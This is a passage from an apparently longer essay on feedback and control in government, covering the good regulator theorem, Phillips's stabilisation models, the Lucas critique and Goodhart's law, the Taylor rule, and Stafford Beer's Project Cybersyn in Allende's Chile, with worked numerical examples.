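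The best regulator may still choose at random between two responses that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regarded this randomness as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator makes exactly one response in each state of the system, so its response is a function of the state, $R = h(S)$, which is all they meant by calling the regulator a model of the system.

### Objections and repairs

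The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called the title and summary "the most misleading" he had seen on a mathematical paper. A model usually means a reconstruction, from limited evidence, of how something works. Conant and Ashby's regulator has nothing to reconstruct, because it already has access to the system's state. They also admitted that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, so the word "every" in the title is wrong.

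The theorem requires so little that a benefits office that rejects every application is, by Conant and Ashby's definitions, a good regulator and a model of its applicants. If the outcome is the decision, it never varies, so its entropy is zero, the lowest any regulator can achieve. The office's response is also a function of the applicant's circumstances, although it is the same for everyone.

Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator does need something like a model. The regulator receives information in at least two stages, and the problem it has to solve is specified only after the first. It must make the best possible decisions while storing as little of the early information as it can. The possible problems must also be varied enough that any difference in the probabilities assigned to the system's states could matter to at least one of them. Under these conditions, the regulator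 must store the probability of each state given the early information, and nothing more. A census office is in roughly this position, since it collects figures before anyone knows whether the government will need them to plan schools or fight an epidemic. But no census office makes the best possible decisions, and Wentworth's proof does not cover regulators that fall short of that.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original result to regulators with imperfect knowledge. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead changed what it means to have a model. They start with a set of acceptable conditions, such as room temperatures between 19°C and 25°C. A regulator is good if, from some starting point, conditions stay in that set indefinitely. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer can list the states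 its surroundings could be in while conditions stay acceptable. After each action and sensor reading, the new list includes every state that is still possible given the old list, the action and the reading. The observer can therefore interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them.

Every good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment, but those beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its beliefs never change, whereas a detective rules out possibilities as clues come in. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. Nor does the theorem prove that a ministry needs to collect more data about its citizens.

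In their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby also distinguished regulators that respond to an error from regulators that respond to its cause. This is a smaller point, but it may matter more to governments. When a cow's blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but cold air on the cow's skin can trigger the same response before its blood has cooled. A regulator that responds to causes can in principle prevent all error, which is impossible for one that responds only to errors. The benefits office could likewise hire staff when a factory announces its closure. But it would need to know how many claims a closure produces, and Wiener's objection about short runs of statistics applies to that kind of knowledge. The theorem assumes that the system's probabilities stay constant or change slowly.

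### Who sets the target

Ashby distinguished regulation from control. The controller sets the target, and the regulator has to reach it despite disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome. Ashby joked that cybernetics and the theory of games were the foundations of "the theory of How to get your Own Way". The mathematics is the same whether the controller is an elected council or the small group that Wiener feared would own Dubarle's governing machine.

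Ashby assumed throughout the book that "outside considerations" had already fixed the goal. That is reasonable in biology, where a cat has to stay dry and a fish wet. A society has no such requirement for most of what its government does, and neither the law nor the theorem can supply a goal. Virgo and colleagues state that the observer chooses the set of acceptable conditions, and that another observer might choose a different set.

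The goal also determines which outcomes count as different. If the benefits office aims only to pay every household within thirty days, all eight kinds of household can have the same outcome, and the office has no error left to correct. The tenants who are £10 short would have to persuade someone to change the goal before the office would treat their shortfall as an error.

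## Feedback models in political science and economic policy, 1954 to 1977

Wiener kept out of social science, but others applied control theory to it. One of the first was A. W. H. Phillips, a New Zealander who had worked as an electrical engineer before becoming an economist. In 1949 he demonstrated a seven-foot machine at the London School of Economics, in which coloured water ran through pipes and tanks to represent money moving through a national economy. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* (2009) repeats a story that the Chancellor of the Exchequer and the Governor of the Bank of England once operated the machine. Phillips built it for teaching, as Scobie (2020) explains in *If Bill Phillips were Governor ...?*, and turned to the control of a real economy in a 1954 paper.

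### Phillips's three corrections

Economists at the time usually judged a policy by the level at which the economy would settle. Phillips (1954), in *Stabilisation policy in a closed economy*, objected that this method ignores the path to that level. A policy that looks satisfactory by that standard might "give rise to undesired fluctuations", or even make a stable economy unstable.

In the simplest part of Phillips's model, prices and interest rates stay fixed and firms adjust their production to demand after a lag. The government can respond to a shortfall in output with three kinds of corrective spending. Proportional correction depends on the size of the current shortfall, integral correction on the sum of all shortfalls so far, and derivative correction on how fast output is changing. Phillips took all three from engineering. *Development of the PID Controller* (Bennett, 1993) describes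 two factory controllers that already combined them in 1939.

A small example with invented numbers shows what each correction does. Suppose output in each quarter equals demand in the quarter before, and people cut their spending by 75p for every pound of income they lose. Demand then falls permanently by £1 billion a quarter. Write $y_n$ for the gap between output and its target in quarter $n$, in billions of pounds, and $g_n$ for the government's extra spending. Then

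$$y_{n+1} = 0.75\,y_n - 1 + g_n.$$

If the government does nothing, lost income reduces spending and output ends up £4 billion below target. If it acts, it can use only the previous quarter's figures. In the table, it spends half of the last shortfall (proportional), a tenth of the accumulated shortfall (integral), or half of the latest fall in output (derivative). The last column combines the proportional and integral corrections.

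| Quarter | No correction | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Proportional and integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.75 |
| 4 | −2.73 | −1.48 | −2.38 | −1.98 | −1.13 |
| 6 | −3.29 | −1.16 | −1.98 | −2.76 | −0.28 |
| 10 | −3.77 | −1.36 | 0.10 | −3.32 | −0.43 |
| 14 | −3.93 | −1.34 | 1.08 | −3.64 | −0.15 |
| Eventually | −4.00 | −1.33 | 0 | −4.00 | 0 |

Proportional correction removes two-thirds of the shortfall and then stops, much as the car with a proportional controller settled just below its set speed. Integral correction eventually removes all of it, since spending keeps growing until output is back on target. But by then government spending is so high that it pushes output more than £1 billion past the target. Derivative correction slows the fall in output but fades as output stops changing, so it does not affect where output ends up. It is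 more useful for damping the swings that other corrections cause.

Stronger corrections can destabilise the economy. In this example, a government that spends £1.20 for every pound of last quarter's shortfall sets off growing swings, as the benefits office manager did with the month-old count. Integral correction does the same once it exceeds a quarter of the accumulated shortfall. Both policies seem moderate, yet without any correction the economy would have settled, though at a lower level. The exact limits depend on the invented numbers, but a real government has longer lags and knows less about them.

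### Easton's cycle

Nobody in Phillips's model chooses the target for output. David Easton, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, was interested in how such choices reach a government and what happens afterwards. In *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965), he described politics as a cycle. People make demands on the authorities and also give support, for example by paying taxes, obeying the law or feeling loyal to the country. The authorities turn these inputs into decisions, which change people's circumstances. The authorities then learn how people react and can decide differently.

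A minister is unlikely to hear a demand from each tenant whom the benefits office leaves £10 a week short. Easton used the term "gatekeepers" for the parties, unions and officials who take up some demands and drop others. If a union takes up the tenants' demand, the ministry may add a box for rent to the benefits form. Landlords may then raise rents, which would start another round of feedback.

If the ministry refuses, the tenants may withdraw some of their support. Easton distinguished specific support, which people give in return for decisions they like, from diffuse support, a general goodwill that helps them tolerate decisions they dislike. Diffuse support gives a government time to correct its mistakes, but it can also hide them, since tenants who trust the government may put up with the wrong payment for years.

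Easton's cycle shows where to look, but it is much less precise than Phillips's equations. It has no units for demands and support, so nobody can use it to calculate whether a government's response is too strong or too late.

### Deutsch's four measures

Karl Deutsch, another political scientist, used a feedback model closer to the engineers'. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch* (2024), he laid the basis for *The Nerves of Government* (1963) during a fellowship in California in 1956–57. He compared a government pursuing a goal with a gunner following a moving target, and proposed four measures of the government's chances of reaching its goal.

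Lag and gain mean nearly the same as in engineering. Load is how far and how fast the target moves, and lead is how far ahead the government can accurately predict the target's position. A heavy load or a long lag makes failure more likely, a long lead makes success more likely, and more gain helps only up to a point.

Suppose a city needs 300 more primary school places every year, which is the load. Its officials wait until the classrooms are full, then take four years to plan and build. Because of that lag, the city is 1,200 places short when the first new school opens. If the officials have been ordering 300 places a year, the shortage stays at 1,200, because new places only keep up with new children. If they have been ordering 600 a year, which is a higher gain, the shortage disappears after another four years. But by then another 2,400 places are on the way, and the city will need only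 half of them over the next four years, so it ends up with 1,200 empty desks.

Increasing the lead would help more than changing the gain. Children start school four or five years after their parents register their births, so officials could use the register to plan far enough ahead to cancel the lag. They could order 300 places a year from the start and have them ready on time, provided not too many families moved into or out of the city.

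### The Lucas critique

The register of births is a good guide partly because the council's plans don't change how many children have already been born. But some parents who read the plans will move house to be near a new school, which makes the forecast for that district too low. In the 1970s economists based a general objection to controlling an economy on this sort of reaction.

The disputed relationship also came from Phillips, who in 1958 compared British wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1957 and found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Other economists replaced wage growth with price inflation, and some treated the resulting curve as a menu from which a government could choose lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. Historians disagree about how many officials ever took it so literally.

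To see how such a menu can fail, suppose that in some country inflation $\pi$ equals the rate people expect, $\pi^e$, plus one point for every point by which unemployment $u$ is below 6%:

$$\pi = \pi^e + (6 - u).$$

For decades people have expected inflation of 2%, so an economist who plots the record finds that inflation is always $8 - u$, where $u$ is the unemployment rate in percent. Unemployment of 4% therefore seems to come with 4% inflation. The government considers that acceptable and holds unemployment at 4%. But each year people move their expectations halfway towards the inflation they have just seen.

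| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Inflation on the old line | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| 4 | 4% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| 5 | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| 6 | 6% | 7% | 2% | 7% |

In the sixth year the government abandons the policy. Unemployment returns to 6%, but inflation is 7% instead of the 2% expected from the old line. The line had been accurate only because people expected 2% inflation, and the government's use of it changed that expectation. Phillips knew that expectations mattered. According to Scobie, he suggested this way of modelling them to the economist Milton Friedman in May 1952.

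Robert Lucas, also at Chicago, made the general argument in 1976. A statistical model of an economy summarises how people behaved under past policies. A new policy gives them reasons to behave differently, which changes the numbers in the model. The model might forecast well while policy stayed the same but be useless for choosing a new one. Lucas also thought people would learn faster than they do in the table, where they underestimate inflation by two points five years in a row. If they understood the government's plan from the start, expected and actual inflation would be equal, and by the equation above unemployment would stay at 6% however much inflation the government created.

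One reply to Lucas, published in *American Scientist*, is that controllers and the things they control always influence each other, and that a stable combination of the two still settles down. That is true, but an engineer has to know how the system will respond to a new controller, and Lucas argued that records from the old one don't show this. A better reply is the evidence that people look ahead less than Lucas supposed. Ray Fair of Yale tested a model of the American economy with and without forward-looking behaviour and found little sign of it, and Glenn Rudebusch of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco reached a similar conclusion. In *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, Chatelain and Ralf (2020) argue that Lucas mistook a difficult measurement problem for an impossible one.

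### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had put forward a similar idea in 1975. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. Humphrey (1986) gives the example of the Phillips curve, which seemed to have held for a hundred years but began to fail when governments tried to exploit it.

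That is probably not the whole explanation, because the steep rise in oil prices in 1973 also pushed up inflation and unemployment together. Scobie reports that the economist Robert Gordon could explain American inflation from 1962 to 2007 much better with a version of the Phillips curve that included such shocks and longer lags. Haldane and Quah (1999), in *UK Phillips Curves and Monetary Policy*, put more weight on government, relating the changing shape of the British curve to changes in policymakers' beliefs about it since the 1950s.

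The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more the indicator distorts the work it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was President Nixon's campaign against crime. Campbell thought its main effect was on the crime figures, because police left some crimes unrecorded and classified others as less serious.

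Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody is dishonest. In the example above, the relationship between inflation and unemployment broke down even though every inflation figure was correct. Campbell's law is about a faulty sensor, as when a benefits office shortens its queue by refusing people quickly.

### Kydland and Prescott against optimal control

By the 1970s many economists had moved on from Phillips's corrections to optimal control, in which a planner writes a formula for how bad each outcome would be and a computer finds the series of policies with the lowest total. In 1972 about 40 economists and 20 engineers met at Princeton to discuss the method, and the Federal Reserve began to experiment with it. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that it was the wrong method for an economy, even if the planner knew exactly how the economy worked and wanted what the public wanted.

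Optimal control usually assumes that today's outcome depends only on past and present actions. This is true of a rocket's position, but people base today's decisions on what they expect the government to do. Kydland and Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. The best plan is for nobody to build there and for the government to spend nothing on flood defences. But once people have built houses, the government's best choice is to protect them. People know this, so they build. The government then pays for defences that the best plan would have made unnecessary, even though it makes the best available choice at every stage.

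The same thing can happen with inflation. Keep the equation from the last example, and suppose the government wants zero inflation and 4% unemployment. It measures how far it has failed by

$$L = \pi^2 + 2(u - 4)^2.$$

If it promises zero inflation, and people believe it and are right, unemployment is 6% and $L$ is 8. But once employers and workers have agreed wages on that basis, the government can reduce $L$ to about 2.7 by creating 1.33% inflation. For any expected rate, its best choice is

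$$\pi = \frac{4 + 2\pi^e}{3}.$$

People who can work this out will expect inflation above zero. Expected and actual inflation are equal only at 4%, where unemployment is still 6% and $L$ has risen to 24. The government would have done better if it had been unable to change its mind, so Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are hard to alter.

Chatelain and Ralf think this conclusion went too far, because Kydland and Prescott ruled out the possibility that people would believe a government that uses feedback. A government has a reason to keep its promises, since it has to deal with the same people next year. Chatelain and Ralf credit the discovery of the problem to two control theorists, Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz, who found in 1973 that control works differently when those being controlled make their own plans.

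### Interest rates that respond to inflation

Feedback survived in central banking. In 1993 John Taylor, an economist at Stanford whose first published work had built on Phillips's model, proposed a rule for setting interest rates. Scobie gives a version of it for the real interest rate $r$, which is the rate after subtracting inflation:

$$r - r^* = 0.5(\pi - \pi^*) + 0.5(y - y^*).$$

Here $y$ is output, and the stars mark target or normal levels. If inflation is two points above target and output is normal, the real rate should be one point above normal. The bank's announced rate therefore has to rise three points, two to keep up with inflation and one to slow it.

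Chatelain and Ralf use a small model to show why the extra point is necessary. A higher real rate discourages spending, and lower spending reduces inflation in the next period. Let $\pi_n$ be the gap between inflation and its target, $F$ the number of points the bank adds to its announced rate for each point of that gap, and $c$ the strength of the effect on inflation. Then

$$\pi_{n+1} = [1 - c(F - 1)]\,\pi_n.$$

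If $c$ is 0.4, the gap shrinks by a fifth each period when $F$ is 1.5 and grows by a fifth when $F$ is 0.5. In the second case, the bank raises its rate more slowly than inflation rises, so borrowing gets cheaper in real terms and the weak correction becomes positive feedback.

Taylor's rule is a form of Phillips's proportional correction, but it does not depend on surprising anyone. If people know the central bank will respond firmly to inflation, they have less reason to expect inflation, which makes the bank's job easier. Scobie describes the rule as the main operating framework of central banks. American Scientist suggests only that it may have influenced the Federal Reserve, and notes that the rule does not account for the instability a controller can cause.

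The two weights of 0.5 are also a choice. A bank that puts more weight on output will accept more inflation to keep people in work, which suits some borrowers and workers better than it suits people living on savings. Mathematics cannot determine what the weights should be, and the rule gives the public no part in choosing them.

### Political conflict in the language of systems

Ida Hoos, an American sociologist, thought systems analysts hid such choices. In the 1960s California hired aerospace companies to study problems such as transport, crime and waste. In *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972), Hoos argued that systems analysts redefined social problems to fit their methods and treated disputes about goals as technical questions. Robert Lilienfeld, in *The Rise of Systems Theory* (1978), called systems theory an ideology that suited administrators and experts, because viewing society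 as a single system makes its conflicts look like faults for specialists to repair.

The benefits office shows what worried them. Taxpayers, landlords and tenants may disagree about whether the state should pay people's rent at all. An analyst who called the tenants' £10 an error and recommended another box on the form would be assuming that someone had already settled the matter.

Easton could reply that his cycle begins with conflict. He defined politics as the authoritative allocation of values for a society, and people make competing demands because what they value is scarce. Deutsch had a better reply. He described power as "the ability to afford not to learn". A powerful government can ignore unwelcome information because other people suffer for its mistakes. In Deutsch's terms, a ministry that ignores the tenants is steering badly, even if its offices run smoothly. He also did not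 treat a government's goals as fixed. *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (Powell, 1985) draws on Deutsch's idea that governments need to be able to invent and carry out fundamentally new policies when conditions change.

Deutsch's reply shows that someone can use the language of feedback to criticise the powerful, but that language is less useful for deciding who is right. A government could quieten the tenants by paying their rent or by arresting their union's leaders, and in Easton's cycle either might relieve the pressure on the government. Anyone who objects to the arrests needs a view about what the government owes the tenants, which the theory of feedback does not provide.

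## Beer's viable system model and Project Cybersyn, 1971 to 1973

Easton and Deutsch described governments as feedback systems, and Phillips modelled an economy as one. In November 1971 Stafford Beer arrived in Santiago to build a feedback system for Chile's government.

Beer had read Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1950, while working in the British steel industry, and had been applying its ideas to companies ever since. His new client was the government of Salvador Allende, a socialist who had narrowly won Chile's presidential election in 1970. Medina (2006), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, describes the government's difficulties in taking over and managing firms. By the end of 1971 it had acquired all the major mining companies and 68 other firms. Workers had seized some factories against its wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms it expropriated in the first year were on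 its list of firms to take over. The governing parties divided the managers' posts equally, whether or not they had enough competent people. Some of the new managers were unqualified or corrupt, and some workers refused to listen to a manager from a rival party.

Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at CORFO, the state agency in charge of nationalisation. He knew Beer's books and wrote to him in July 1971 to ask for advice. When Beer explained his plan to Allende that November, the president insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". Most later arguments about the project concern whether it was, or could have become, any of these things.

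### Five functions, one inside another

The plan rested on Beer's viable system model, his account of the five functions that any organisation needs to survive. He based these functions on the human nervous system. He took the word "viable" from embryology, where it means capable of independent existence, as Thomas (2006) explains in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*

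An imaginary cement works has a quarry, two kilns and a packing plant, which do the actual work (operations). They share a railway siding, so somebody keeps a timetable to stop them getting in each other's way (coordination). The works manager divides fuel and staff between them and checks what they produce (day-to-day control). A planner watches the outside world and estimates how much cement the country will need in five years (foresight). The manager and the planner will often disagree. For example, the manager may want both kilns running this year when the planner wants to close one to enlarge it. The director has to choose, and over time such choices decide what kind of business the works will be (policy).

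Each viable unit contains smaller viable units and sits within a larger one, an arrangement Beer called recursion. Thomas compares it to a set of Russian dolls. The whole cement works is one part of its sector's operations, and the whole sector is one part of the operations a ministry oversees.

| Function | Cement works | Building-materials sector | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Quarry, kilns, packing plant | Cement, brick and glass firms | Industrial sectors |
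| Coordination | Timetable for the siding | Shared delivery schedules | Common transport plans |
| Day-to-day control | Works manager divides fuel and staff | Committee divides fuel between firms | Officials divide imports between sectors |
| Foresight | Plans for a new kiln | Forecasts of housebuilding | Simulations of the economy |
| Policy | Director | Head of the committee | Minister |

Beer wanted most decisions to stay at the lowest level that could handle them. Ashby's law of requisite variety gave him a reason, since no minister has enough distinct responses to deal with every kiln in the country. Thomas quotes a passage on the higher levels, which should make "only that degree of intervention that is required to maintain cohesiveness".

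Beer also claimed that every viable system has this structure, which is harder to accept. Peter Checkland, a systems theorist who reviewed one of Beer's later books on the model, complained that Beer assumed his position instead of arguing for it. Foresight is a good test of the claim. According to Medina, the vast majority of Chile's state enterprises had no level of management for it, and Beer noted that most firms elsewhere had none either, yet those firms had survived. Either somebody in them was planning informally, or a firm can do without foresight for years. The model is more convincing as a checklist of jobs that an organisation may be neglecting.

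### Four components

Beer and Flores's team called their system Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". It had four components.

Cybernet was a network of telex machines, which exchange typed messages. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an excerpt adapted from her 2011 book, the state telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage that the previous government had bought but never installed. The team used them to connect nationalised firms to CORFO in Santiago, and sometimes persuaded reluctant factory managers by promising them a free machine. Metaphorum's *Cybersyn*, an account by Beer's followers, adds that some remote factories sent their daily figures to the nearest telex by horse.

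Software called Cyberstride searched these figures for signs of trouble. It ran on a mainframe, the only computer on which the government could spare time. Consultants at Arthur Andersen in London wrote a temporary version, while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one. Other engineers visited the factories to decide what to measure and chose about five quantities for each, such as energy or raw materials. The designers also included absenteeism, which they treated as a measure of "social unease".

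CHECO, short for Chilean economy, was a simulator on which officials could try out a policy before they adopted it.

The operations room had seven chairs in a circle, facing inwards, with screens on the surrounding walls. Anyone in a chair could change the display by thumping large buttons on it. Beer said this made the room suitable for workers' committees, whose members might not be able to type. He also said it would eliminate "the girl between themselves and the machinery", meaning the typist. Medina takes the remark as a sign that the designers expected men to keep holding power, and that "workers" meant factory workers and excluded clerical workers.

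### One number on its way up

In February 1973 Beer explained the system in a public lecture, "Fanfare for Effective Freedom". One of his examples was an output of 600,000 tons, which could belong to the imaginary cement works. With its existing equipment and staff the works could produce 800,000 tons, which is its capability. If the government invested in it and removed the bottlenecks, it could produce 1,000,000 tons, which is its potential. Beer combined the three figures into three ratios:

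$$\text{productivity} = \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{capability}} = \frac{600{,}000}{800{,}000} = 0.75$$

$$\text{latency} = \frac{\text{capability}}{\text{potential}} = \frac{800{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.8$$

$$\text{performance} = \text{productivity} \times \text{latency} = 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$$

Low productivity is mainly the works manager's problem, because he is getting too little out of the plant he has. Low latency is a problem for planners and investors. Since the ratios have no units, an official can compare a cement works with a textile mill, or follow either from day to day, without knowing how to make cement or cloth.

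But two of the three figures are estimates. If the manager cuts his estimate of the works' capability to 650,000 tons, its productivity rises to 0.92 even though it produces no more cement. Latency falls to 0.65 and performance stays at 0.6, so an alert official would notice a change but could not tell whether the manager had lied. Campbell warned about this kind of pressure on indicators. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in notes on Medina's book, observes that she never mentions the fudging of figures and suspects that the possibility may not have occurred to anyone involved (*Project Cybersyn*, 2022).

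Cyberstride then checked whether a change in a ratio was meaningful. It used a method that P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens had published in 1971, which assigns probabilities to four explanations of a new reading. Suppose the works' daily performance normally varies around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and today it is 0.54. The low figure may be chance variation, a temporary drop caused by a power cut, a step to a lower level because part of a kiln has broken, or the start of a downward slope caused by a worsening fuel shortage.

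The software weighs each explanation by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{reading}) \propto P(\text{reading} \mid \text{explanation}) \times P(\text{explanation}).$$

The table uses invented starting probabilities. It assumes that a blip or a step lowers performance by 0.06, that a slope lowers it by another 0.06 every day, and that no second change follows. A reading of 0.54 is three standard deviations below the value expected if nothing has changed, so it is about 1% as likely under that explanation as under any of the others. The last three columns show the software's conclusion for each of three possible readings the next day.

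| Explanation | Beforehand | After 0.54 | Then 0.60 | Then 0.54 | Then 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 9% | 14% | 1% | under 1% |
| Blip | 6% | 55% | 85% | 3% | under 1% |
| Step | 2% | 18% | under 1% | 95% | 1% |
| Slope | 2% | 18% | under 1% | 1% | 99% |

After one low reading, a blip is the most likely explanation, but there is a 36% chance of something more lasting. The second reading removes most of the doubt. A program that raised the alarm at every low figure would often send the manager to investigate a power cut that had already ended, so waiting an extra day makes the alarms much more accurate.

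Once the software has found a lasting change, Beer's design sends the warning only to the responsible manager, who has a set time to deal with the problem however he likes. If nothing improves in that time, an algedonic signal goes up to the sector committee, and if the committee also fails, the signal goes on to CORFO. "Algedonic" comes from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, and Beer used it for an alarm that bypasses the normal levels of management.

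The works has a set time to repair a fault before the committee hears of it. Beer called choosing these deadlines "designing freedom". The works produces about 1,640 tons a day, so a fault that cuts output by a tenth loses 164 tons a day. With a ten-day deadline, about one day's output is lost before anyone outside the works hears of the fault. A one-day deadline would reduce that loss, but the committee would keep interrupting repairs already under way.

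The deadlines also limit how many problems reach the top. In an invented example, 100 firms each report five figures a day and the software flags 2% of them, so managers get ten warnings. If they fix nine of the ten in time, the committees hear of one problem a day, and if the committees do equally well, CORFO hears of one every ten days. This is how Beer hoped a small office could oversee a whole economy without being overwhelmed.

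### The case against old figures

Beer argued in the lecture that a government working from old data can destabilise the economy it is trying to steady. Before Cybersyn, Chile's economic statistics took about six months to collect. Suppose output swings above and below its target in a twelve-month cycle,

$$y(t) = A \sin\left(\frac{2\pi t}{12}\right),$$

with $t$ in months. Six months is exactly half a cycle, so $y(t-6) = -y(t)$. A correction of $-g\,y(t-6)$, which the government intends as negative feedback, is therefore equal to $+g\,y(t)$. The ministry stimulates the economy at the height of the boom and restrains it in the depths of the slump. If its figures were only a few days old, the same correction would come at nearly the right time.

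The argument is sound, but it covers only one delay in the loop. A ministry that learns of a broken kiln the same afternoon may still wait six months for an imported part.

Daily reporting also partly addresses Wiener's objection that economic statistics come in short runs. A factory that reports every working day produces as many readings in about six months as monthly reporting would in ten years. But conditions in Allende's Chile could change a lot in six months. Firms changed owners, managers and suppliers while engineers were still modelling them, and Beer later wrote that the model "could not adequately represent" the changes of those years.

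### What existed by September 1973

Medina reports that by May 1973 Cybersyn included, "to some degree", 26.7% of the nationalised industries, which earned half of the sector's revenue. Cybersyn's four components had reached very different stages.

| Component | Intended use | State by September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Daily figures from every nationalised firm | In regular use, though managers often forgot to report |
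| Cyberstride | Early warnings, first to managers and later to higher levels | Running, but slow |
| CHECO | Trials of economic policies | Experimental models only |
| Operations room | Up-to-date displays for making decisions | A prototype that never came into working use |

Beer admitted in his lecture that people set the screens by hand and that the system was unproven. The screens showed slides, and Shalizi cites Medina's finding that graphic designers had to draw every chart. Metaphorum describes a room with networked computers and electronic screens, but the project had one mainframe, so that description cannot be right.

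Cyberstride produced its first printout in March 1972, and Beer telexed a colleague in London, "The whole thing was impossible and we did it." But the first mainframe was so busy that results sometimes took more than 48 hours, so the team moved to another. Shalizi thinks the software failed completely at its intended job, because problems had become serious by the time anyone received a warning. Medina judges it more favourably because, from late 1972, CORFO used the telex figures to write a daily report for Allende with data only several days old, rather than six months old. Both judgements may be correct, since week-old figures are too late to help with a broken kiln but recent enough for a minister deciding which industry needs fuel this month.

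When the team tested the simulator on national statistics, the results were wrong, and Beer and his colleagues blamed the age of the data. Either old data or a bad model could explain the errors, and the team never had the fresh data that might have shown which was at fault. Shalizi found no sign in Medina's book that any decision-maker consulted the simulator.

### The October strike

The telex network proved useful in an emergency it was not designed for. In October 1972 about 40,000 truck drivers went on strike against Allende's government, and shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them. Flores set up an emergency centre at CORFO with 20 telex machines. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day and called the noise "indescribable". Messages came in about blocked roads and shortages of fuel and raw materials. Officials compared these reports with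 the positions of the trucks they still controlled and sent back instructions. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks.

This was a working feedback loop, in which people did the comparing and deciding. It did not use Cyberstride or the operations room, and Shalizi thinks ordinary telegrams would have worked as well. Telex's main advantage over the telephone was that it left a written record.

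Beer's followers at Metaphorum claim that everything important had reached its destination within 24 hours and that the strikers gave up. They also date the strike to 1973, a year late. Their claim that the strikers gave up conflicts with Medina's account of a settlement in which Allende had to bring three senior military officers into his cabinet. Shalizi concludes more modestly that the network gave the government more time and a better bargaining position. Nobody can say how much more time, because there was no similar strike without the network to compare it with.

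Flores became minister of the economy soon afterwards, partly because of this success, and then lost much of his faith in the project. Chile had runaway inflation, little foreign credit, falling copper prices and a growing black market. The government already knew about these problems but lacked effective responses to them, which faster information would not provide.

### Central control and the managers' freedom

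In January and February 1973 the press began to take notice of Cybersyn. The Chilean magazine *Ercilla* ran a headline about Mr Beer's big brother, and the right-wing *Qué Pasa* told its readers that the government was controlling them by computer. In Britain John Adams, reviewing Beer's lecture, called the system "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny" that would work equally well for a slave and his master. Herb Grosch, an American computing expert, was closer to the truth about the state of the equipment. He refused to believe that Beer's team could have built such a system in a few months, and thought this was good for humanity.

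Beer replied that the design protected autonomy. Cyberstride discarded ordinary figures, so higher officials would see only exceptions, and only after the manager had had a chance to correct them. He thought the purpose of the whole system determined how much freedom each unit should have, and that people could in principle calculate that amount.

As a description of the design, this is a fair answer to the charge of constant surveillance. But every figure still went to a computer in Santiago. Only a rule required the staff there to wait before informing anyone else, and they did not follow it. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent the results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the managers. In a passage of Medina's book that Shalizi quotes, the staff alerted the firm, the telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, at the same time.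 The two accounts differ about the managers, but in both the centre had the news before any deadline could expire.

A computer in each factory would have been a stronger safeguard, because the figures could have stayed there until the manager missed his deadline. This was not feasible in Chile, where the three main American suppliers had installed a total of fewer than 50 computers by 1968.

Better equipment would not have resolved Adams's second objection. Beer wrote that liberty was computable for any system "whose objectives are known". Adams pointed out that Chileans were fighting over what those objectives should be, and that a tool for reaching objectives would strengthen whichever side held it. In 1981 the philosopher Werner Ulrich made the point more generally, arguing that the model could keep an organisation stable but gave the people in it no help in choosing its purpose. Ashby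 had openly left the choice of goals to someone outside his theory. The gap is more serious for Beer because he promised freedom, and in his scheme the goal also determines how much freedom each unit gets.

Thomas defends Beer by arguing that the critics used the word "freedom" loosely and overlooked distinctions Beer had made. He also applies a test from Karl Popper's political philosophy and concludes that Allende's government was not hostile to democracy. This second argument defends the government more than it defends Beer's tools. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems, which distressed him. That April he warned that his tools "could become instruments of oppression" if people took them without the rest of the design.

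Beer's intentions are fairly clear. Pickering (2004), in *The science of the unknowable*, finds in all of Beer's projects the belief that nobody can know the world well enough to master it, and that surprises will keep coming. That belief is a good reason to leave decisions to the people nearest the problem, but officials in a crisis have strong reasons to centralise them. During the October strike, the only time the government relied heavily on the network, it used the network from the centre, against the strikers. These strikers were the government's opponents, but a later government with daily figures on absenteeism could have used the same machines to find and break a strike by factory workers.

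### The workers' part

Managers' freedom from Santiago did not necessarily change anything for the people who worked under them. Allende had wanted more than autonomy for managers. When Beer reached the policy function at the top of his diagram, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). The remark was generous, but the design gave the people no way to set policy beyond voting, which they could already do.

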